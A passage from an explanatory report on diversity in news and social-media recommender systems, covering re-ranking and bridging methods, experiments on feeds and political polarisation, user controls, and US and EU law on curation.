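Suppose football articles have 600 readers on average, with a standard deviation of 200, and chess articles have 30, with a standard deviation of 10. A football article with 700 readers scores 0.5 and a chess article with 50 readers scores 2. An ordinary popularity list would put the football article first, but the binned method ranks the chess article higher.

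In their simulation, this lowered between-user diversity and raised within-user diversity. All users received the same scores, which led them to the same items, but those items came from many genres. Users consumed better items than they did without recommendations, but the items were further from their own tastes. Overall, users benefited about as much as they did from ordinary popularity-based recommendations.

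The result depends on how the publisher defines the genres. If all sport is one genre, football will crowd out chess as before. If every minor sport has its own genre, some genres will contain only two or three articles, and a few clicks could send one of those articles to the top of everyone's page.

The "skewed top pick" method raises both kinds of diversity. The service ranks items by:

*skewed score = estimated quality × (distance from the mainstream)^δ*

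It then recommends the top quarter. With δ at 1, an item of quality 100 that is 2 units from the mainstream scores 200, while one of quality 90 that is 15 units away scores 1,350. Qualities in the simulation cluster around 100 and distances run from 0 to about 30, so the ranking depends mostly on distance.

Users with mainstream tastes then tried niche items on both sides of the middle, which widened their range without moving their average much. Users with niche tastes stayed close to what they liked. Feeds became broader and less alike, but users benefited about as little as with no recommendations and consumed lower-quality items than with popularity-based methods. The approach might suit a music service's "explore" page, where a few bad songs do little harm, but it would be a poor basis for a front page.

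Anwar and colleagues report no live test supporting either method. A publisher that tries the binned method should also count shared stories, since readers' average genres can converge even when the readers have no stories in common.

### Approval across opposed groups

Bridging promotes items that win approval from people who usually disagree. The simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. Suppose 95% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's approve of a post, while a second post gets 60% and 55%. The first has the higher average, but bridging ranks the second higher because its lowest approval is 55%, compared with 30% for the first.

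Community Notes, the feature through which users of X add context to posts, uses a statistical version that doesn't need to know anyone's party:

*predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's side × note's slant*

The software estimates all of these from past ratings. If one side rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the last term explains the pattern and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. If both sides rate a note highly, its slant can't explain that, so its estimated helpfulness rises. X displays notes with high estimated helpfulness.

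Because bridging favours the same items for both camps, it should lower between-user diversity across the divide. It doesn't ensure that each feed is varied, since the approved items could all cover a few topics, such as floods and animal rescues. It also doesn't show people the other side's case, because a forceful argument for either side will tend not to win approval from both camps. An article calling for action on domestic violence would have scored badly when most people considered such violence a private matter. Fraser's counterpublics therefore have good reason to distrust a feed that relies on bridging alone.

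*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several rankings on real feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on the desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit. The study covered 9,386 people, including a control group. For 1,433 of them, a method called Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.

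These users spent significantly less time on X, with no clear change on Facebook or Reddit. The other four rankings appeared to increase time on X, so changing the feed doesn't necessarily reduce use. The main results cover attitudes and platform use, not how much closer the two parties' feeds became. Diverse Approval relied on predicted approval, so a service that copies it should check whether supporters of both parties actually like the posts it selects.

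### Fitting the method to the target

The table matches the methods to the four combinations of high and low diversity.

| | Each feed narrow | Each feed broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeds alike** | Common places on one subject, as in an emergency | Common places on varied subjects; the binned method |
| **Feeds differ** | Calibration to each user's own narrow interests | Maximal marginal relevance on each personal list; the skewed top pick |

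Bridging can bring opposed camps closer, but it must be combined with another method to keep each feed broad. Calibrating feeds to a common mix helps with the top-right combination only if the publisher also adds shared stories.

Higley and colleagues warn that re-ranking methods often conflict, because each re-orders the same list for a different purpose. A newspaper that wants its readers to see the same events on a page that also covers varied subjects could fill the places reserved for shared stories first and lock them. It could then use maximal marginal relevance to fill the remaining places, counting the shared stories as already chosen. If two of these are about a war, the method will favour other subjects for the places below them. Measuring both the number of shared stories and the variety of the page after each step would show whether the second step had undone the first.

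### How the methods fail, and what the logs show

The soup recipe is irrelevant filler that raises the diversity score because it resembles nothing else on the list. In the logs, variety rises while relevance drops sharply in the positions that the re-ranking changed, and readers skip the articles there or leave them quickly. Mulder and colleagues found another sign of filler at the most diverse setting, where the most frequently recommended article appeared on two to four times as many lists as before. They suspect that the software kept choosing the same few outliers, since an article unlike all the others raises the diversity score of any list. Some publishers disappeared from the lists as a result. Counting how many lists each article appears on would catch this early.

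Wrong labels are harder to spot, because the diversity score is calculated from them. The software in the media frames study labelled 67% of American test articles correctly but only 53% of Portuguese ones. If errors are independent, both labels are right in just 28% of Portuguese pairs, so many articles labelled with different frames may share the same one. Implausible totals are a warning sign. The software labelled a third of the Danish articles "morality", a frame it had identified poorly in the Portuguese test, and only 0.27% "political". A publisher should have people label a few hundred of its own articles and recalculate the diversity score with their labels. If the improvement disappears, it came from labelling errors.

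A list can also include more sources without adding new facts or arguments. Five newspapers may carry the same agency report, or five columnists may make the same argument. When this happens, the number of publishers per reader in the logs rises while the number of story chains stays flat, and many of the articles share long passages of text. Several reports on one event may still be worth showing if someone has checked that they take different positions.

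Users may ignore a list that departs too far from their tastes. Anwar and colleagues found that when δ was large enough, simulated users consumed much the same things as they did with no recommendations. These users learn from experience how well recommendations predict what they will enjoy, and stop relying on those that predict little. On a real site, the recommended list would become more diverse while what people read stayed the same. Clicks on the list would fall towards the rate for randomly chosen articles, and readers would use search or section pages more.

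Low clicks alone don't prove that people are ignoring a list. Higley and colleagues note that many newsletter subscribers read only the headlines, so a reader can learn of an event without clicking. Time spent is also an unreliable guide. Across all five of Stray and colleagues' rankings, people spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X but reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The decline in reported experience was clearest for the ranking that added news and the one that challenged political stereotypes. A publisher therefore needs a control group and an occasional survey, as well as its logs.

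Common places can also be filled with articles that every reader would have seen anyway. Suppose four of ten places are common, but the ordinary ranking already showed three of those articles to every reader. The overlap rises only from 3 ÷ 17, or 0.18, to 0.25, because the four common places add only one shared article. To detect this, the publisher can run the ordinary ranking in the background and record which common articles it would have shown to each reader.

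The popularity measures that Holzleitner and colleagues used at Aftenposten, such as the average popularity of recommended articles, could provide a quicker check. If articles in the common places were already among the most-read before editors put them there, putting them there adds little. This is especially likely for occasional readers, who stuck most closely to popular articles in the Aftenposten test. Editors could instead use those places for important stories that the ordinary ranking shows to few readers, such as a council's plan to close a hospital.

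## Whether a different feed changes what people know and think

Two people can read the same page every day and still disagree about it. The experiments on podcasts, shopping and news sites recorded what people opened, which is weak evidence of what they came to believe. To find that out, researchers have to change people's feeds and then ask them what they know, which policies they support and how they feel about their political opponents.

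Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users in spring 2025. The largest group consisted of younger people who knew that software chose their posts but still leaned strongly towards content that confirmed their beliefs. Because the survey collected answers only once and included no experiment, it can't show whether their feeds strengthened this leaning or the leaning shaped their feeds.

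### How the same column can push two readers apart

There are good theoretical reasons to think a different feed could either reduce or increase opinion polarization. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) compares two families of mathematical models of how people influence one another's opinions.

In reinforcement models, a person's opinion depends on the arguments they have come across. A simple version scores the opinion as the number of arguments for something minus the number against it, divided by the total. A reader who knows three arguments for a carbon tax and one against has a score of 0.5. Another argument for the tax from a like-minded friend would raise that score to 0.6, while one against it from an opponent would lower it to 0.2. In these models, people therefore become more extreme when they see agreeable material and more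 moderate when they see opposing material.

Rejection models assume that people move towards opinions close to their own and away from opinions far from them. Suppose that opinions run from 0 to 100 and that a reader shifts by a tenth of the gap between their own view and the writer's, towards the writer unless the gap is above 50, and away if it is. After reading a column by a writer at 70, a reader at 30 moves to 34 and a reader at 10 moves to 4. This widens the gap between the two readers from 20 points to 30.

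| | Like-minded material | Strongly opposed material |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement models | More extreme | More moderate |
| Rejection models | Closer to the source | More extreme |

Personalisation therefore polarises people in the reinforcement models but protects them from polarisation in the rejection models, where even extremists drift back towards the middle over time because the similar people they meet are mostly a little less extreme. Keijzer and Mäs think real behaviour may combine the two, and that the evidence does not yet show when each applies.

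The models also suggest that the kind of content people have in common matters as much as the amount. If one reader knows three arguments for the tax and one against, and another knows one for and three against, their scores are 0.5 and −0.5. If both then read an article with two new arguments on each side, and find them all persuasive, their scores move to 0.25 and −0.25, which halves the distance between them. A column that calls one of them a fool could easily push them further apart.

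Contact between opposed groups is often unfriendly. Dubois and Renna, in *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment*, cite research on Twitter conversations about Catalan independence, in which the two sides talked to each other but were confrontational. They add that people who read the other side only to refute it are unlikely to become less polarised.

### Early experiments with opposing views

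Two well-known experiments showed people more content from the other political side and got different results. In a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American partisans to follow accounts with opposing politics on Twitter for a month. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* reports that polarisation rose among Republicans, and that Democrats moved in the same direction but not significantly. Ro'ee Levy's 2021 experiment changed which news outlets people subscribed to on Facebook. Keijzer and Mäs report that content from the other side made people feel less negative about the opposing camp but did not change their political opinions.

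Bail's result for Republicans fits the rejection models. Levy's result doesn't fit either family of models neatly, because people came to dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more. Political scientists call hostility towards the other party affective polarisation, and it can change while opinions on policy stay the same. Levy's result is mildly encouraging for Sunstein, who wanted people to hear their convictions challenged. But neither experiment gives an editor reason to expect that readers who see the other side will come to agree with it.

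The largest tests ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and were published in 2023. In one, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Another experiment cut the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

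These treatments were long and changed feeds substantially, so their null results should count against the idea that re-ordering a feed, or showing less from like-minded sources, quickly changes people who have used a platform for years. They are weaker evidence about how the algorithm affected those people when they first joined.

They also did not test what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed at once, because participants' friends mostly kept their old feeds and went on posting as before. Keijzer and Mäs argue that in a network, a small change for each user can have a large collective effect once it passes a threshold. This can happen in models, but nobody has shown that any platform is close to such a threshold.

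### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm on might have effects that switching it off doesn't undo. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological feed of accounts the user follows, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

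The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, positive numbers mean a more conservative position or, on Ukraine, a more pro-Kremlin one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
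| All these attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect on all the political attitudes, and switching it off affected none of them. For example, 25% of the people who moved to the algorithmic feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. A small sample can't explain the null result for switching off, because 3,759 participants had started on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one.

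The researchers think this happens because people keep following accounts that an algorithm introduced them to. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, so even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. This would also explain the null results at Meta, where participants taken off the algorithmic feed kept the friends and pages it had helped them find. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts.

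The experiment supports the earlier worry about letting one company influence what millions of people see. X's algorithm showed both Democrats and other users a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed did. Attitudes seemed to change mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly changed among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the algorithm widened the policy gap between the parties without making them dislike each other more.

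The algorithm may also have given users more posts in common. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, and posts that popular probably reach many of the same people. The main results do not measure overlap between users, so it is unclear whether the participants' feeds grew more alike. If they did, the additional shared posts were not mainly news, because posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the feed to 11%, while those from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. A social network could therefore show its users more of the same posts and still leave them with fewer public events to discuss.

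### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The participants on X had already used social media for years. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the recommendations more tightly by building a site that looked like YouTube and filling it with real YouTube videos. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

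In three of these, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four options. Balanced recommendations included two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the opposing side, while slanted recommendations included three and one. People who already had clear views began with a video from their own side, and moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. People watched for 23 minutes on average.

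The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), a week before the viewing and straight after. These three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, yet the slant of the recommendations mostly had no detectable effect on policy views. Both exceptions came from the same experiment on the minimum wage. With slanted recommendations, conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative than with balanced ones, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative.

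Liu and colleagues defend the length of the treatment by noting that the median exposure in comparable persuasion experiments was 101 seconds. But the two groups' viewing differed very little, and that matters more than the length of exposure. Slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by six percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. With four choices each, that comes to about a quarter of a video for a liberal and half a video for a conservative. The experiments therefore show that a moderate slant in one sitting does little, but not what a year of watching different videos would do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

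The opening video had a clearer influence. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, there was no discernible difference. This is consistent with variety within a feed diluting the effect of any single item, but a significant result in only one group is weak evidence that the video's effect differed between the groups.

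The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a recommender leads people to ever more extreme material. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme. The sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than the others. Liu and colleagues also analysed YouTube's actual recommendations on their topics and found that it recommended slightly more moderate videos after extreme ones.

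They also describe an earlier experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their attitudes. Given these results, fear of radicalisation is a poor reason for a news service to diversify its readers' feeds. A publisher that wants to show each reader a wide range of material needs another reason, such as the reader's own interest in discovering things.

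### Taking hostility out of the feed

The experiments so far varied which side people heard from, or let a platform's algorithm decide. Tone may matter more than side. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with those in a chronological feed. The posts selected by the algorithm expressed more hostility towards political opponents, and readers said these posts made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. These were reactions to individual posts, which may pass quickly.

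*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing less hostility in a feed would improve how people feel about their political opponents. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could re-order their feeds on X. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then for seven days a language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of political facts. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight.

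One experiment moved hostile posts far down users' feeds, and the other added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Each had a control group whose feeds were unchanged.

| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
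| Warmth when asked within the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger when asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness when asked within the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both experiments found effects in the same direction, which makes the results more convincing than either would be alone. The effects also don't seem to come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect of the extension. But the effects are small and imprecisely estimated. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. *Science* published the experiment in 2025, and Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports an average change of about two points in each direction in the published version.

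Piccardi and colleagues compare the gain in warmth with about three years of rising hostility between the American parties, but this doesn't show how long the gain lasts. They measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, and by then the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant. If warmth towards opponents fades as quickly, a platform would have to keep hostile posts low in the feed permanently to preserve the benefit.

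In the experiment that added hostile posts, people grew colder towards their opponents after seeing more posts from their own side. Rejection of opposing views can't explain this, because the added posts agreed with the participants. The effect is closer to reinforcement, except that it increased dislike of the other party. An editor who hides opposing columns to avoid provoking a reader could therefore still make that reader more hostile, if the columns the reader agrees with are full of contempt.

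This supports Sax's view that a recommender should limit provocative material while leaving room for real conflict. It also partly supports bridging, since posts that both sides approve of will usually be free of insults. However, Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts without looking for posts with cross-party appeal, so their results don't show that such posts would add any benefit once hostile ones were demoted. Demoting hostility is also less restrictive than bridging, because a forceful argument can stay in the feed even if one party's supporters hate it.

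Even so, the definition of hostility matters a great deal. Suppose a campaigner posts that a compromise between the parties would betray a minority. The post opposes bipartisanship, and may well also express distrust of the other side's account of the facts. It would then have two of the four features needed for demotion. Fraser's objection to rules of polite debate applies here, and a platform that used this method would need to check whose posts it was demoting.

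A platform may be able to use this method without losing much engagement. In both experiments, there was no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they shared or liked posts, though the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might detect small differences.

### Tolerance

Defenders of varied feeds usually want people to understand views they don't hold, as well as feel warmer towards those who hold them. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues tested this in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* with a news app that collected articles from Swiss outlets of different political leanings and hid which outlet each article came from. Participants used the app for five weeks. Of the 151 in the final sample, 88 saw the newest articles first, 35 got articles that matched their politics, and 28 got articles from across the political spectrum.

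The diverse selection included at least one article for every political position but gave slightly more space to the centre, so that everyone would have some articles in common to discuss. The software estimated each article's position from the politics of the people who read and liked it. This avoids having to judge the article's content, but the estimate may reflect who reads the article more than what it argues.

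Afterwards, people in the diverse group agreed more strongly that they could relate to opinions different from their own. Heitz and colleagues report that the effect was greater among conservatives. Their published coefficients imply something more awkward. On a political scale from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal), the estimated effect of the diverse feed on this five-point answer was:

*effect on tolerance = 1.44 − 2.57 × political position*

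The estimated effect on tolerance is a very large gain of 1.44 points at 0, the conservative end of the scale, and shrinks to 0.16 at 0.5. It turns negative above about 0.56 and reaches a loss of 1.13 at the liberal end. The overall benefit therefore comes mainly from a handful of conservatives. The diverse group had 28 people, and a straight line fitted to so few can't be trusted at its ends, so this result doesn't prove that diverse news makes liberals less tolerant.

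The comparison with the chronological group has another weakness. The software could recommend an article to the other two groups only after at least five people in the chronological group had read it, so these groups received articles that had already attracted some interest. Comparing the diverse group with the group that got matching politics avoids this problem. Tolerance was still higher in the diverse group, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.043). The researchers measured tolerance with a single statement, only after the five weeks, and surveyed only people who had used the app a good deal. The three groups did not rate the diversity of their news differently.

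The study is best read as a promising pilot. Readers found a page with a common centre and a range of views around it as useful as the other versions, which suggests that they would at least tolerate such a page. The study offers little support for the claim that diverse recommendations depolarise a society.

### Knowledge and a common agenda

The case for synchronising feeds depends more on whether people know about the same public issues than on warmth or tolerance, but there is much less evidence about this knowledge. Heitz and colleagues found no difference between their groups in political participation or "political knowledgeability", but they measured the latter by asking people to rate their own knowledge, interest and ability to take part, not by testing them on facts. In the fourth YouTube experiment, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, whether or not the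 videos became more extreme, but people can sincerely say this after watching a misleading video.

One experiment suggests that knowledge and polarisation can fall together. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for about a month. Those who left knew less about current news than those who stayed. Their opinions also ended up further from their own party's average, as Keijzer and Mäs describe, although their views of President Trump did not become less extreme. Using Facebook seems to have kept people better informed while making members of the same party more alike in their opinions. A public broadcaster that judged its feed only by polarisation might therefore consider the feed a success when its audience was just hearing less news.

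As with Fragmentation, an average over all pairs of readers can hide a split into political camps, so a publisher that surveys its readers should compare pairs from the same camp separately from pairs from different camps.

Heitz and colleagues asked participants to name the five news issues they had encountered most. Comparing these lists between pairs of users would have shown whether the shared articles in the centre gave people a common agenda, but the main results don't include this comparison. A publisher could run this test cheaply by comparing the overlap between readers' lists with and without reserved places for common stories. If two readers each name five issues and have three in common, their Jaccard overlap is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43.

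Even a good test of that kind would not measure common knowledge in Chwe's sense. Most of the experiments described here changed the feeds of scattered individuals, who had no reason to think that their neighbours were seeing the same things. Arias's soap opera experiment in Mexico suggests that knowing this could make a large difference. Null results from private feeds are therefore weak evidence against the benefits of openly shared news.

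To test those benefits, a regional broadcaster could randomly assign whole towns, rather than individuals, to different versions of its app. In some towns, the app would show every user the same three stories each day, labelled as going to everyone in town. In others, it would show everyone the same stories without the label, and in the rest it would personalise the whole page. After a few months, interviewers could ask people factual questions about the stories, how many of their neighbours they thought had heard of the stories, and which local issues they considered most important. A difference between the labelled and unlabelled towns would show what people gain from knowing that the news is shared, beyond what they learn from reading it.

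## Who sets the balance: editors, users and the law

A broadcaster that shows the same three stories to a whole town decides what its users will have in common. Editors and owners can claim part of that decision because they run the service, users because the feed is meant for them, and lawmakers because the decision also affects people who never open the app.

### What editors and owners can claim

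An owner's best legal argument is that choosing and arranging other people's material is a form of speech. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this argument to social feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned 2021 Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. Its main sponsor said the companies were silencing conservatives.

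Five justices reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own content standards to its main feed, much as an editor does with an opinion page. They relied on earlier cases, including one in which the Court struck down a Florida law giving political candidates a right of reply in newspapers that criticised them. A platform's choices remain protected even if it carries nearly everything users post. Texas wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints, but the Court held that a state may not do so by changing what private speakers say. A state may still widen access to information by other means, such as competition law.

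An American law requiring every feed to carry opposing views would therefore probably fail. The same reasoning protects a newspaper whether it gives all its readers one front page or personalises every position.

The Court struck down neither law, however, and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. In a footnote, it also declined to decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards, are protected. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) concludes that platforms will have a substantial burden of proof when they claim protection for curation that doesn't enforce their guidelines. On this reading, a company that decides what all its users should see may have a stronger claim than one whose software simply maximises clicks, because only the first has made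 a judgement about content. The digital rights group EFF reads the decision more broadly, and treats selecting and recommending users' posts as inherently expressive.

The European Media Freedom Act gives European editors a similar protection by barring governments from interfering in the editorial decisions of media companies. It defines editorial responsibility as control over both the selection and the organisation of material, which plausibly includes how a newspaper ranks its own articles.

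These rules protect editors and owners from governments. They don't settle what an owner owes to readers.

### The charge of paternalism

A platform acts paternalistically when it overrides people's wishes for their own good. Adding science to a football fan's page for the fan's benefit is a clear example. Putting an election story on everybody's page is different, because much of the benefit goes to other people, who need their neighbours to know about the same election. The better objection to showing everyone the same stories is that an unelected company is setting the public agenda, which remains a problem even if the company means well by each reader.

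Every ranking steers people, including a feed ranked by clicks. Platforms often make this point in reply to complaints about steering, but it doesn't address the objection of a user who accepts being steered but objects to not being told about it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, point out that most attempts to diversify feeds adjust the output without letting users choose how much variety they want or what kind. They also cite research in which people express broad, long-term goals, such as seeing opposing viewpoints, that aren't evident from their clicks. A more varied feed can therefore be closer to what a user wants than one based on past behaviour. This is a good reply to the charge of paternalism, provided the platform has asked users what they want.

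A practical test is whether the policy would still work if users knew about it. Stories shown to everyone and labelled as such pass easily, and Chwe's argument about common knowledge implies that the label makes them work better. A social network fails the test if it quietly moves a user's feed towards views it considers healthier and expects that the user would object if they found out.

How much steering is acceptable also depends on how easily people can leave. Newspaper subscribers can switch to another paper, but someone who leaves a social network may lose touch with friends, so the network's owner has a weaker basis for treating continued use as consent.

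Editors can therefore legitimately choose the stories that all users see and set a minimum for variety. They should label those stories, explain the minimum, and respect any setting a user has explicitly chosen.

### What readers did with more control

In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when readers can adjust a recommender themselves. The paper went online in July 2026 but comes from a 2024 conference, and the researchers recruited their 102 participants in late 2021. All were Americans who had voted in 2020 and passed a short test of political knowledge.

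The system recommended articles from a collection of 40,000 on 11 political topics. Each had a rating for its political stance, from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Participants first answered questions about their views and interests, which gave the recommender a starting profile. It then ranked articles by:

*score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × average of topic match and stance match*

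Each participant voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour, and the system learned from each vote. Half the participants could only vote. The other half also had a panel that showed the topics and average stance of their 200 top-ranked articles, with sliders for changing both. They could ask, for example, for more articles about taxes or for more conservative articles about abortion.

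The researchers measured variety as the entropy of those 200 articles across the five stances, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured extremeness as the average distance from the political centre, from 0 to 2. The table shows how each measure changed during the session. The researchers also divided participants into thirds by their starting value on each measure.

| Change during the session | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
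|---|---:|---:|
| Variety, everyone | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Variety, middle third at the start | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Variety, most varied third at the start | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| Extremeness, everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Extremeness, least extreme third at the start | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Extremeness, most extreme third at the start | about 0 | −0.40 |

Overall, within-user diversity fell by almost the same amount with and without the sliders. A fall of 0.17 is roughly the change from a list split evenly among four stances to one split evenly among three. Among readers with sliders, lists that began at the extremes moved towards the centre, while lists that began near the centre moved slightly outwards.

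A feed can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. A list of only centrist articles scores 0 on both measures, whereas a list split evenly between the two extremes has the maximum extremeness of 2 and a variety of 0.43. Editors have some evidence here that controls will moderate what people read, but almost none that controls will broaden it.

Even the support for moderation is tentative. Each third contained only 34 people, divided between the two groups. The researchers tested four hypotheses on each measure, so they also reported a stricter significance threshold (p < 0.0125), and none of the differences between the groups met it.

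The panel's effect on awareness may be more useful. People without it agreed that they had seen diverse political views, but they agreed much less after seeing a chart of their articles' stances. This fits Pariser's complaint that people can't see their bubbles. People with the panel felt better informed about how recommenders work but enjoyed the system less, perhaps because it took more effort.

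The study did not measure between-user diversity. Liberals' lists moved towards the centre with the sliders, and conservatives' lists moved towards the centre in both groups. This may have brought the two camps' average stances closer without giving them more articles in common.

### How many people use controls

The experiment also can't show how many people would use such a panel, because it opened automatically after every five articles. Wu and colleagues interviewed 19 people about a TikTok mock-up with sliders for weighting each kind of personal data, and found that they wanted active influence over their recommendations. But people who agree to discuss new controls are a poor guide to what others would do with them.

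Better figures are scarce. About a quarter of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used X's chronological feed, so a simple and visible switch can probably attract a large minority, though survey panel members may not be typical users. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the European Commission was still looking in August 2025 for a contractor to help it learn how often people use such options.

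### Why separate choices don't make a shared agenda

Even heavy use of controls would not give people the same news. Suppose a day has 30 important stories and every reader asks for three. If the software picks each reader's three independently and at random, two readers will have 0.3 stories in common on average. Every reader gets the important news they asked for, but most pairs share no stories. For readers to see the same news, someone has to choose the same three stories for all of them.

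A user can choose to let an editor do this, through a setting such as "show me today's common stories". The benefit depends on how many others do the same. If a quarter of users independently turn the setting on, both people in a random pair will have it on about 6% of the time. If it is on by default and a tenth of users turn it off, the figure is 81%. Whoever sets the default therefore has more influence over the shared agenda than any individual user.

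When readers are shown a story they would rather skip, they spend their own time on it, while much of the benefit goes to others. Users can legitimately decide which subjects they want more of, how much variety they want, and whether software may use their past behaviour. But the size of a common core of stories is a collective decision, and one user opting out doesn't show that everyone else should do without it.

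### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has two main rules about recommenders. Article 27 applies to online platforms, which distribute material that their users provide. It requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders, including the most significant criteria for what they suggest, and any options for users to change those parameters. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article's wording.

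This rule doesn't directly affect either kind of diversity. A platform can disclose that it uses past clicks, recency and popularity without revealing whether its users have anything in common.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer an option without profiling for each recommender. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests and behaviour. The rule covers platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021) describes a proposal to turn personalisation off by default from Christel Schaldemose, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on the law. The proposal failed, so users have to opt out.

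The effect of opting out depends on what replaces the personalised feed. A list of the most popular posts would show everyone the same items and lower between-user diversity. A chronological feed of the accounts each person follows could leave users' feeds as different as before or make them more different. On X, the algorithmic feed showed far more popular posts than the chronological one, so people who opt out there may have fewer posts in common with other users. The range of content each user sees could also widen or narrow. Article 38 therefore gives users a choice without aiming at either kind of diversity.

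Amazon argued that Article 38 violated its freedom of expression. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union agreed that the article interferes with that freedom but held that consumer protection justifies the interference. A company may still offer profiling, and may decide how to present products to people who refuse it. The ruling differs less from the American decision than it first seems, because Texas wanted to control which viewpoints stayed in the feed, while Article 38 adds an option and leaves its content to the company. The case also concerned a shop, so it doesn't show that a European law could impose a balance of political views.

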